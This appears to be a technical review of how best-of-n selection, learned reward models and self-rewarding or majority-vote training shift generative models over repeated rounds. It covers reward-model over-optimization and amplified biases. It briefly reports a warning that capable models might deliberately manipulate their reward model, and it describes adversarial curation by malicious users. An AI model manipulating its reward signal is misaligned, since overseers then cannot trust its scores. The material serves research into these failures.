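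The density for a single draw is 1, so the ratio p_new/p_old is also n·u^(n−1). Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n draws, E[log u] is −1/n, so:

**KL = log n − (n − 1)/n**

With natural logarithms, this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 for n = 4 and 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 for n = 64, so sixteen times as many draws move the distribution only about five times as far.

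*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when the generator rarely writes the same response twice. In the paper's example, a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

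The bound holds for any scorer, good or bad. It limits how far one round of selection can move a model, but does not indicate whether the change is an improvement. Further rounds can move the model beyond that limit.

### When a higher score means worse responses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. They then selected responses with these smaller models and scored the selected responses with the 6-billion-parameter model.

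The smaller models' scores kept rising as selection got stronger, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. This is over-optimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n selection followed a simple curve:

**True gain = d · (α − β·d)**

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast errors in the reward model reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

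The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain from a weak reward model peaks at n = 4, it is gone by about n = 34. If the gain from a better one peaks at n = 64, some remains until about n = 890,000. One round of best-of-n selection with a good reward model is therefore unlikely to leave responses worse than at the start.

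Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between score and true quality. The first is random error. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the score. This explains why quality lags behind the score, but random error of this kind would never make quality fall. The fall probably comes from the second cause, which is responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

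Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection but did not over-optimize more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two generator sizes.

In the theory Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 to log M, so they justify at most about 2.3 more KL divergence, or about ten times as many draws.

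The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. The square root of log M fitted the peak gain closely, even when simulated disagreement had flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain. Growth proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse.

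Both experiments probably understate the problem, because they used a reward model to define true quality. If human raters are swayed by confident or flattering answers, a reward model that copies them perfectly would count as free of error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also warn that more capable models might deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their curves would not predict.

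### What learned scorers add

Despite these biases, the case for learned scorers is strong. For essays, advice and conversation, the alternatives are to have people read the samples or to keep them without judging quality. A biased scorer can still be much better than no selection, as human comparisons of RAFT models suggest. Developers can also measure a scorer's biases with controlled pairs and correct some of them. Fein and colleagues' corrections mostly needed only about 500 examples per dataset.

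Learned scorers are useful even where an answer check exists. Experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Mang and colleagues showed that these scorers can recognize correct answers in unexpected notation and penalize right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

They can also extend a small number of known answers to a large number of open questions. In Kato and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the classifier selected from solutions to 100,000 problems without known answers, and the strictness of the selection made a clear difference:

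| Training data | Samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.2% |
| 200 problems with known answers | 200 | 26.6% |
| The same, plus all generated solutions | 100,200 | 25.6% |
| The same 200, plus solutions marked "true" | 34,931 | 27.4% |
| The same 200, plus the most confident of those | 3,111 | 30.1% |
| 3,000 problems with known answers | 3,000 | 30.6% |

Kato and colleagues got better results by keeping only the classifier's most confident verdicts than by using eleven times as much data. They measured confidence by entropy, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one word. The probability of the chosen word alone hardly helped separate good samples from bad ones.

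The mathematics test had only 500 questions, so the rise from 26.6% to 30.1% is 17 or 18 more correct answers. A second experiment, in which an eight-billion-parameter model wrote small programs to answer questions about images, gave a similar result. Accuracy was 51.8% with 200 known answers, 54.1% with the classifier's selection added, and 54.5% with 2,000 known answers. In both experiments the generator and the classifier started from the same model, so the selection did not rely on a stronger model.

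## How a fixed scorer's bias grows over rounds

A slight bias in a scorer does little damage in one round of selection, but it can come to dominate the data over many rounds because each round starts from what the previous one left. Ferbach and colleagues worked out how this happens when the scorer never changes.

### The same multiplication every round

The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures per request and lets them pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from samples that people selected.

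The analysis gives each of K samples a chance of being picked proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its score. If K is very large, one round changes an ideal learner's distribution as follows:

**p_new(x) = p_old(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]**

Each round multiplies the weight of x by e^r(x), so after t rounds the probability of x is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p_0 is the first model's distribution.

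Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training, maximizes the model's average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The solution is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β), which matches the formula for t rounds of selection when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1, and twenty rounds have the same effect as β = 0.05. Each extra round is equivalent to weakening the penalty, even though the developer has changed no setting.

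Suppose that a model writes in two equally good styles, each 50% of the time, and that the scorer gives one of them 0.2 more. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the favored style would win 55% of direct comparisons, a bias that a developer could easily overlook. With a very large K, each round multiplies the ratio between the styles by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After ten rounds the ratio is e^2, or about 7.4 to 1. This table gives the favored style's share, including the slower growth with a small K:

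| Rounds | K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 5 | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Choosing between only two samples roughly halves the speed at which the favored style takes over, but doesn't prevent it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar slowdown with fewer candidates in a simulation. Diversity declined gradually over 20 rounds with 16 or 32 candidates per choice. It fell quickly with 256 or more, and adding more candidates beyond that made almost no difference.

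The bias grows even when the scorer is good at judging quality. Suppose each score is the sample's true quality plus the 0.2 bonus for the favored style, and quality varies the same way within both styles. With a very large K, the ratio of the favored style to the other still grows by 22% per round. The samples get better, but nearly all of them end up in the favored style.

The gap of 0.2 could accurately reflect people's preferences. A reward model would learn the same gap from a population in which 55% of people prefer one style and 45% the other. Twenty rounds of selection would then reduce the minority's preferred style to 2% of the output.

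### Trading variety for score

The average score rises every round until the samples stop differing in score. For a very large K, averaging e^r over the new distribution gives E[e^2r] / E[e^r], which equals the old average plus Var[e^r] / E[e^r]. (Var is the variance.) Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for any K:

**E_new[e^r] ≥ E_old[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_old[e^r] / e^r\***

Here r\* is the highest score that the first model's samples reach. The next round can gain more when the scores vary more, but each gain reduces that variation. In the two-style example, with scores of 0 and 0.2 and a very large K, the first round raises the average of e^r by 0.011, the eleventh by 0.004 and the twenty-first by 0.0007.

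The distribution stops changing only when every sample has the same score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the first model's distribution restricted to the highest-scoring samples, as long as the first model gave those samples some probability. If a single sample has the highest score, the model ends up producing only that sample. Yi and colleagues found a similar convergence to a selector's center in regression.

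Samples that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions relative to each other. A coarse score, such as a grade from one to five, should therefore preserve more variety than a fine one, because many more samples share the top grade. Traits that do not affect the score also survive within the top group, though finite sampling causes some drift.

### Rankings keep pushing and pass marks stop

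The formula also applies to a hand-written program that gives each sample a number. A fixed pass mark, however, changes the distribution only in the first round. It gives a weight of 1 to samples that pass and 0 to the rest, so the first round removes everything that fails. An ideal learner then writes only samples that pass, so the selector keeps all of them and the distribution stays the same. This holds for an answer check and for a filter that keeps every response a reward model scores above 0.8. It is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result.

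Best-of-n selection grows stronger with every round, with no stopping point. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper, that taking the best of N samples from a best-of-N distribution is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. The best of N draws falls below quantile u of the original model's scores with probability u^N. If the next model reproduces the distribution of those winners, the best of its N draws falls below the same level with probability (u^N)^N, or u^(N²). After M such rounds, the result matches best-of-N^M from the first model. Five rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-1,024, and ten rounds equal best-of-1,048,576.

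Keeping a fixed percentage of the samples also pushes again each round, because the cutoff rises as the model improves. The following table shows where the average output of an ideal learner would rank among the first model's outputs, in percent:

| Selector | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark, met by 25% of the first model's outputs | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
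| Top 25% of each round's outputs | 87.5 | 96.9 | 99.2 | 99.95 |
| Best of 4 | 80.0 | 94.1 | 98.5 | 99.9 |

Repeated rounds can lead to the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. With the weak reward model in the earlier example, the gain in true quality is gone by about n = 34. Three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-64, so they would leave the responses worse than at the start. With the better reward model, some gain remains until about n = 890,000, but ten rounds of best-of-4 would exceed that. These figures assume an ideal learner and the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to a single round, so they indicate only the scale of the problem.

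Whether a filter uses rules or a learned score doesn't determine whether its bias grows over rounds. The filter in *Zephyrus-R1* consists entirely of rules, but it selects the shorter responses among those that pass its answer check, so responses could keep getting shorter each round. With a learned scorer that has a fixed pass mark, they would stop getting shorter after one round.

Repeated filtering with a pass mark removes more wrong answers if the scorer's verdicts are partly random. On hard prompts, the learned scorer in the earlier example raised the share of correct answers from 5% to 24% in one round and to 92% in three. The 92% figure assumes that the scorer makes fresh mistakes each round, so a wrong answer it once accepted may fail the next time. If it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, every wrong answer that passed the first round would pass again, and the share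 would stay at 24%. A language model judge whose verdicts vary between runs gives a result between these two.

Real models also keep generating some of the kind of samples that the filter rejects, so even a fixed filter has something to remove in later rounds. For example, an answer check might reject a notation used in 17% of correct answers. An ideal learner would drop the notation after one round, while a real model might only halve its use each round, from 17% to 8.5%, 4.3% and 2.1%. Both approach the same end point, where the notation is gone, and the filter does not then start to favor some of the remaining answers over others.

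### Image classes that no one preferred

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They first trained an image generator on the collection's 50,000 training images. In each round, they generated 50,000 new images with the model and selected 2,500 for retraining by simulating choices among K candidates at a time.

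In one version, an image's score depended on the probability a classifier assigned to it showing an airplane. Within ten rounds, the model produced almost only airplanes, as the theory predicts.

The second version is more informative because its score was not tied to any particular class. The classifier gave each image a probability for every class, and the score was the highest of these probabilities multiplied by 15. An image recognized with 99% confidence scored 1.35 more than one recognized with 90% confidence, which made its weight almost four times as large. The average score rose every round, and the class shares, which started nearly even, became increasingly uneven.

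The likely reason is that the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so scoring images by confidence indirectly favors those classes. Chance is unlikely to be the main cause, because three independent runs gave very similar curves, and random drift would have favored different classes in different runs. It could still have moved the shares somewhat, since 2,500 images contain only about 250 of each class.

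A developer inspecting the images one at a time would probably have missed the problem, because individual images became more realistic by one standard measure. But the FID of the whole set became much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the uneven class shares.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that in language models, too, selection can amplify a trait correlated with quality, even when the scorers do not favor the trait itself.

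### Language models trained on their own traits

The formula also predicts that retraining without selection has no systematic effect on a trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, provide evidence for this in language models. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output.

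Without selection, the traits mostly stayed constant or faded. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 rounds without growing. When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs counted as amplifying a trait, which required a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In these runs, slightly changing the amount of data could turn growth into decline. The models also tended to become incoherent as the trait grew. In one run, a model that had become extremely fond of luck answered mostly in emojis.

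The outcome changed when Roe and colleagues added a constant preference. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to imitate users who always prefer the newer version. When training continued from the latest model, traits such as superstitious optimism often grew round after round, sometimes to an extreme. No scorer judged the responses, so the experiment does not directly test Ferbach and colleagues' theory, but it shows the same contrast between copying a distribution and repeatedly pushing it in one direction.

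Restarting each round from the original model mostly prevented the growth. In the one configuration where a trait still grew, the growth stopped after the second round. The ideal learner in the formula would not benefit from a restart, because it reproduces its training data wherever it starts. Real models learn only part of what a dataset contains, which is probably why restarting them limits how far they move from the original model.

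### Mixing in reference data

Another remedy is to add reference data to every round, either human-made data or samples from the first model. Ferbach and colleagues write the mixture with a number λ, the amount of selected data for each unit of reference data:

**p_new(x) = (1/(1 + λ)) · p_ref(x) + (λ/(1 + λ)) · p_old(x) · w(x)**

Here w(x) is the selection weight, scaled to average 1. A repeat of the CIFAR-10 experiment used λ = 1/2, so two-thirds of the training data was real images and one-third was selected ones. The class shares stayed roughly even. The average score still rose at first and then levelled off, so selection remained of some use.

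The mixture sets a floor under every sample's probability. If a tenth of the data is reference data, nothing can fall below a tenth of its probability in that data, however low it scores. The upper limit needs more work. A choice among K samples can multiply a probability by at most K. Suppose that no sample is currently more than c times as likely as in the reference data. After the next round, the ratio is at most (1 + λKc)/(1 + λ). Setting this equal to c and solving gives c = 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)). The model starts at the reference distribution, where the ratio is 1, so it never exceeds this limit. Since the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, it follows that:

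**KL(p_t, p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), if λ < 1/(K − 1)**

The condition requires selected samples to make up less than 1/K of the mixture. That is less than half when each choice is between two samples, less than a quarter when it is among four, and less than 1.6% when it is among 64. The argument also works for best-of-n selection, because it relies only on selection multiplying a probability by at most K. RAFT trained only on the best of 8 to 32 responses, so it is far outside the condition. The CIFAR-10 run with λ = 1/2 satisfies it only if each choice was between two images, in which case the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

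Failing the condition does not mean that a model will collapse. The two-style example settles at a stable mixture whenever there is any reference data at all. This table gives the favored style's final share for a very large K, if the reference data contain both styles equally:

| Reference data in each round | Final share of the favored style |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 52% |
| Half | 55% |
| 10% | 79% |
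| 1% | 97% |
| None | 100% |

Half the data is enough to hold the bias to about its level after one round of pure selection. Ten percent keeps the favored style from taking over completely but leaves it almost four times as common as the other.

Reference data limit improvements in the same way as they limit biases. If the 0.2 advantage came from better reasoning instead of style, a developer would want the share to reach 100%, but using reference data for half the training set would keep it at 55%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data, provided that scores there vary, but the guaranteed gain is smaller than with selection alone. The penalty in RLHF also limits improvements along with biases.

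### Selection by people with other aims

Reference data pull a model back towards the reference distribution, which helps only if the developer wants the model to be close to that distribution. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied what happens when some of the people choosing samples are trying to damage the model, for example on behalf of a competitor.

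In one theoretical analysis, honest users choose samples by one score and malicious users by another. If the two scores are positively correlated across the model's samples, the honest users' average reward keeps rising despite the malicious users. If the scores are negatively correlated, that increase is no longer guaranteed, and the average may fluctuate or fall.

In a test on CIFAR-10, simulated users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. With honest selection, the model generated more and more airplanes. When malicious users targeted 20% of the comparisons, the least popular classes came to dominate. When a random 20% were corrupted instead, the model still produced a reasonable share of the favorite classes, though results varied considerably between runs. As with imperfect answer checks, systematic errors did much more damage than random ones at the same rate.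 The images did not look noticeably worse.

Wei and Zhang then mixed in real images in different proportions. The class shares moved back towards those of the real data, but not towards those the honest users preferred. They conclude that a limited amount of real data is not a sufficient defense. This follows from the mixture formula, because the selected data keeps moving the shares away from what honest users prefer, and the reference data contains no information about those preferences. For a developer who only wants even class shares, the same result would be a partial success.

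Using more human-selected data does not always help either. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that train partly on each other's output, as models trained on web data may do. For a single model, more human selection always improves the match with its users' preferences. With two models, selection for one also changes the other, which in turn affects the first. The paper identifies conditions under which increasing the share of human-selected data for one model weakens its alignment with its own users or even reverses the effect.

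### Taking turns with several scorers

Falahati and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no reference data. For each choice, a random draw determines which of several scorers to use. With two scorers, r₁ and r₂, and a probability q of using the first, the ideal learner follows:

**p_new(x) = p_old(x) · (q · e^r₁(x) / E[e^r₁] + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x) / E[e^r₂])**

The boost a sample gets from each scorer depends on that scorer's own average. As samples that score well under r₁ become rare, E[e^r₁] falls, so each remaining one gets a larger boost whenever the first scorer is used. Falahati and colleagues prove that if the samples the two scorers rate highest are different enough, both groups remain, in proportions close to q and 1 − q.

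Two scorers protect the styles much less when their preferences differ only slightly. Suppose one scorer gives the first style 0.2 more and the other gives the second style 0.2 more. Both styles survive if the scorers take equal turns, but under the formula a style dies out if the scorer that favors it gets less than about 45% of the turns. With a gap of 2, 12% of the turns would be enough for the style to survive.

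Their CIFAR-10 results show a similar sensitivity to how turns are split between two scorers that favor different classes. With equal turns, the final images were as varied as a set of about three equally common classes. That fell to just over two classes with a 40–60 split and barely more than one with a 30–70 split. Using five scorers, each favoring its own class, gave much more variety, as expected when more classes are favored.

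A test with three learned image scorers is more convincing because none of them was built to favor a class. After 25 rounds, the FID was 60 to 72 with one scorer, 52 to 58 with two, and about 44 with all three. The images' scores from a given scorer stayed varied mainly when that scorer was in the rotation.

Falahati and colleagues also ran 30 rounds on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with one scorer for helpfulness and one for safety. The model generated 500 responses per round. Selecting for only one of these qualities reduced the other. Alternating between the scorers kept both at competitive levels. It also made the wording more varied. About 60% of word pairs were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with either scorer alone.

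Applying two scorers one after the other to the same samples does not have this effect, because their weights multiply. Since e^r₁ · e^r₂ = e^(r₁ + r₂), the pair acts as a single fixed scorer. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a model whose owner selects samples first and whose users select afterwards. If some samples are the favorites of both, only those survive, and the favorites of just one side disappear. When the two sides agree completely, variety shrinks even faster.

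Rotating among reward models also reduces only the biases that the models don't share. Most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased against hedging, so rotating among them would probably still eliminate hedged answers.

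## Scorers that change along with the model

A fixed scorer pushes a model in the same direction every round. Developers can counter this by updating the scorer as the model changes. The result depends on whether the new judgments come from people, from the scorer labeling its own training data, or from the model being trained.

### Why a scorer goes stale

As the generator trains, it produces more responses of kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons its reward model learned from. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model's responses mostly have low rewards, so the reward model becomes unreliable on the high-reward responses that the improved model produces.

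By the best-of-n calculation, an ideal learner's average output after five rounds of best-of-4 ranks in the top 0.1% of what the first model wrote. If a reward model is trained on 1,000 comparisons from the first model, only about two of its 2,000 training responses would be in that range.

The usual remedy is to have people compare responses from the latest model and then retrain the reward model. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), training five successive versions of its chat model as new human comparisons came in. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the reward model selected the responses to train on. After that, it also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model before sampling again. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples, and the smaller models trained on the responses selected from them.

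The generator's best sampling temperature also changed between versions. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. With 10 to 100 responses per prompt, the trained chat model produced its highest-scoring responses at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, perhaps because training had made its output less varied.

### Four rounds with a refreshed reward model

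In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether refreshing a reward model prevents over-optimization. Their simulation, similar to that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. A much smaller language model wrote the responses, and small reward models learned from comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. Each of the four rounds ended with PPO training.

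With only the first round's reward model, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, but with the fourth round's reward model it stayed positive at that divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score shrank from round to round. Most methods gained little after the third round, however, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

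A reward model trained only on the latest round's comparisons did much better than the first reward model, which was trained on the same number of comparisons. Training on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the successive reward models' scores or parameters was no better than using the latest model alone, though some ways of combining larger reward models came close to pooling.

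Restarting the generator from the original model in every round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, the generator over-optimized early, and better reward models in later rounds did not undo the damage. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The simulation leaves out the biases of human raters, which new comparisons can't correct if the raters share them.

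### A reward model that labels its own data

Human comparisons are expensive, so some developers let the reward model label new comparisons itself. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a first reward model on 15% of a human-labeled dataset. It then estimated, for pairs of answers without labels, the probability that each answer was good. Two tests determined which pairs to use:

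- **Clear contrast:** one answer has a probability above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
- **Wide gap:** the two probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.

| Probabilities for the two answers | Clear contrast | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.56 and 0.44 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | No | No |

If enough pairs pass the contrast test (about 600 for HH-RLHF), the reward model trains on those. If not, it trains on the pairs that pass the gap test, and if too few pass either test, training stops. Each round also reuses the pairs from earlier rounds. For each pair, the loss is zero once the answer labeled as better leads by a set margin:

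**Loss = max(0, margin − (r_better − r_worse))**

Because the reward model produces its own labels, this loss widens the score differences it already assigns. The model can still improve on unclear pairs if training on clear ones generalizes to them. The filter removes low-confidence labels but keeps wrong labels that have high confidence. For example, if the first reward model had learned to prefer longer responses, pairs with very unequal lengths would be among those it labeled with the highest confidence.

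On average, the method improved results by 7.88% over the first reward model. The final reward models came close to those trained on all the human labels and sometimes did better. These tests covered four language models and four datasets, so the gain is not specific to one setting. However, the language model began training only after the reward model was finished, so the experiment did not test a scorer that labels the output of a generator adapting to it.

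*ConsistRM* (2026) averages the labels a sample has received in all rounds so far to make this kind of training more stable, so one noisy early label matters less with each round. Averaging does not correct a label that is wrong in the same way every round.

### One model as writer and judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) used the same model to write responses and score them. Llama 2 70B generated responses, graded them using a judging prompt, and was then trained with DPO on the resulting preferences. Over three rounds, it improved at both following instructions and judging. The final model outperformed several leading models of the time, including Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a language model as the judge.

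One argument for this method is that judging may be easier than generating. Solving an equation can take many steps, while checking a solution only takes substituting it into the equation. If a model can recognize good answers more reliably than it can write them, its judgments can help it write better ones. Self-preference matters less here because the model wrote every response it judges.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical account of a simpler version, in which the model does not write any judgment. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Each round maximizes the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the current model. As with RLHF, the solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the reward:

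**p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · e^(β · log p_old(x)) = p_old(x)^(1 + β)**

Each round therefore raises all probabilities to a power and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose that a model has three possible responses to a question and that β = 1:

| Rounds | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

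In the theory, κ measures a model's lack of confidence as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. Here κ falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. Fu and colleagues say an update fails on a question if the most likely response still has a probability of at most one half. They prove that in the worst case the failure rate after a single update is at least on the order of √(κ · log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from and n is the number of samples. A model that starts out very unsure can therefore fail to become confident in one round. Over several rounds, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially.

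This guarantee holds whether or not response A is correct. If A is correct, the model's accuracy rises from 45% to 95% without any outside label. If A is a common mistake, the same training makes the model give that wrong answer 95% of the time. The gain when A is correct is real, because the trained model can find in one attempt an answer that previously took many attempts and a vote.

### More votes and wrong majorities

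Most self-scoring methods for mathematics label answers by majority vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favor a less probable one.

More votes fix only the sampling problem. For questions with two possible answers, the chance that the vote is correct is:

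| Chance of a correct answer in one attempt | 1 vote | 15 votes | 65 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| 40% | 40% | 21% | 5% |

On questions that the model usually gets wrong, additional votes make the majority label more likely to be wrong. The votes also agree more as the model becomes surer of its mistake, so the level of agreement can't reveal the problem. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with question difficulty, and that training on them makes the wrong answer more common in the next vote.

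*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives evidence that a training update can make the correct answer more likely even on questions where the majority answer is wrong. If every question were separate, a wrong majority could only grow stronger, but their main training runs combined 256 questions in each update, and all of them changed the same parameters. A question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the measured change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and Wilson, Huang and Huang estimate that the update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

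The effects of wrong labels on the update partly cancel if they are unrelated to each other. The useful part of the update grows in proportion to the number of questions, while unrelated errors grow only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 questions to 256 multiplies the useful part by 16 and the errors by 4.

Errors that follow a common pattern do not cancel. Reversing a random 30% of the true labels left the average direction of the update unchanged, but reversing 30% by a rule based on response length destroyed it. Scores from a learned reward model also gave a measurably worse direction than true labels, because the model gives higher scores to the same kinds of response on every question. Majority-vote labels were as good as true labels by this measure, even though many of them were wrong.

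That result holds for single updates. Wilson and colleagues found that after a whole training run, the model trained on true labels still gave more accurate majority answers on new questions. The model trained on votes mainly became better at giving its majority answer in a single attempt.

### When agreement replaces accuracy

The main objection to self-scoring is that it adds no new information about correctness. A model can learn to make better use of what it knows, but if it makes the same mistake in answering and in judging, the mistake is scored as a success. Longer training runs support this objection. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on majority votes eventually made accuracy on held-out questions collapse just as the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct.

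*From the Inside Out* (2026) compared votes with true labels as training signals on the 2024 AIME. When the model trained on votes, its answers came to agree with each other much faster, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how much of the damage comes from the judge changing along with the generator. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safely, using its own verdicts as rewards, and used GPT-5 to measure how many answers were actually acceptable. By reversing some verdicts, they could set how often the model's judgments agreed with GPT-5's at the start:

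| Initial agreement | Change in acceptable answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

They then repeated the training with a frozen copy of the judge after an identical first update. At 72.1% initial agreement, the share of acceptable answers fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge kept changing and by 0.1 points when it was frozen. At 17.0% initial agreement, the share fell by a further 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 points with the frozen one. At 72.1%, therefore, most of the damage came from the feedback between writing and judging, and very little came from the first set of bad labels.

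The threshold of roughly 80% may not hold for other tasks. About 90% of the starting model's answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time. The threshold also moved when Zhu and colleagues used a smaller model.

### Falling and rising label accuracy

Some systems have a model write its own questions as well as its answers. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers each of them several times. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe it, the majority answer becomes the label, and the question writer's reward depends on p, the share of answers that match it:

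**Reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|**

A question with 50% agreement gets the full reward of 1, and one with 90% agreement gets 0.2. A penalty for near-duplicates keeps the questions varied. The aim is to find questions at the edge of the model's ability, but the model's votes on these questions are also unreliable.

Wang, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a four-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on held-out mathematics questions peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth. To track how much was new in each round, they trained a small language model on one round's data and measured how much harder the next round's data was to predict. This difference reached zero in the third round, so the loop had stopped producing new material one round before accuracy peaked.

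*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a second check on the labels. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and the procedure continues only if they disagree moderately. The model is then shown its two most common answers, one at a time, and told each time to assume the answer is wrong and solve the problem again. If both new attempts reach the same result, that result becomes the label.

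*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 2,000 easy problems with known answers and 18,000 harder problems without them. Its method, EasyRL, first trains the model on the easy problems. The model then attempts each hard problem twice and accepts the answer if both attempts agree. It reconsiders the less uncertain of the remaining problems and leaves the rest for later rounds. In every round, the model also trains on the easy problems with their true answers.

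The table compares the accuracy of the labels. The AERO figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters and the EasyRL figures for one with 1.5 billion:

| Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERO, majority vote | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| AERO, second check | 72.3% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 50.9% |
| EasyRL, selected from all hard problems | 31.9% | 37.1% | 38.3% | – | – |
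| EasyRL, selected from leftover problems | – | 24.7% | 13.8% | – | – |

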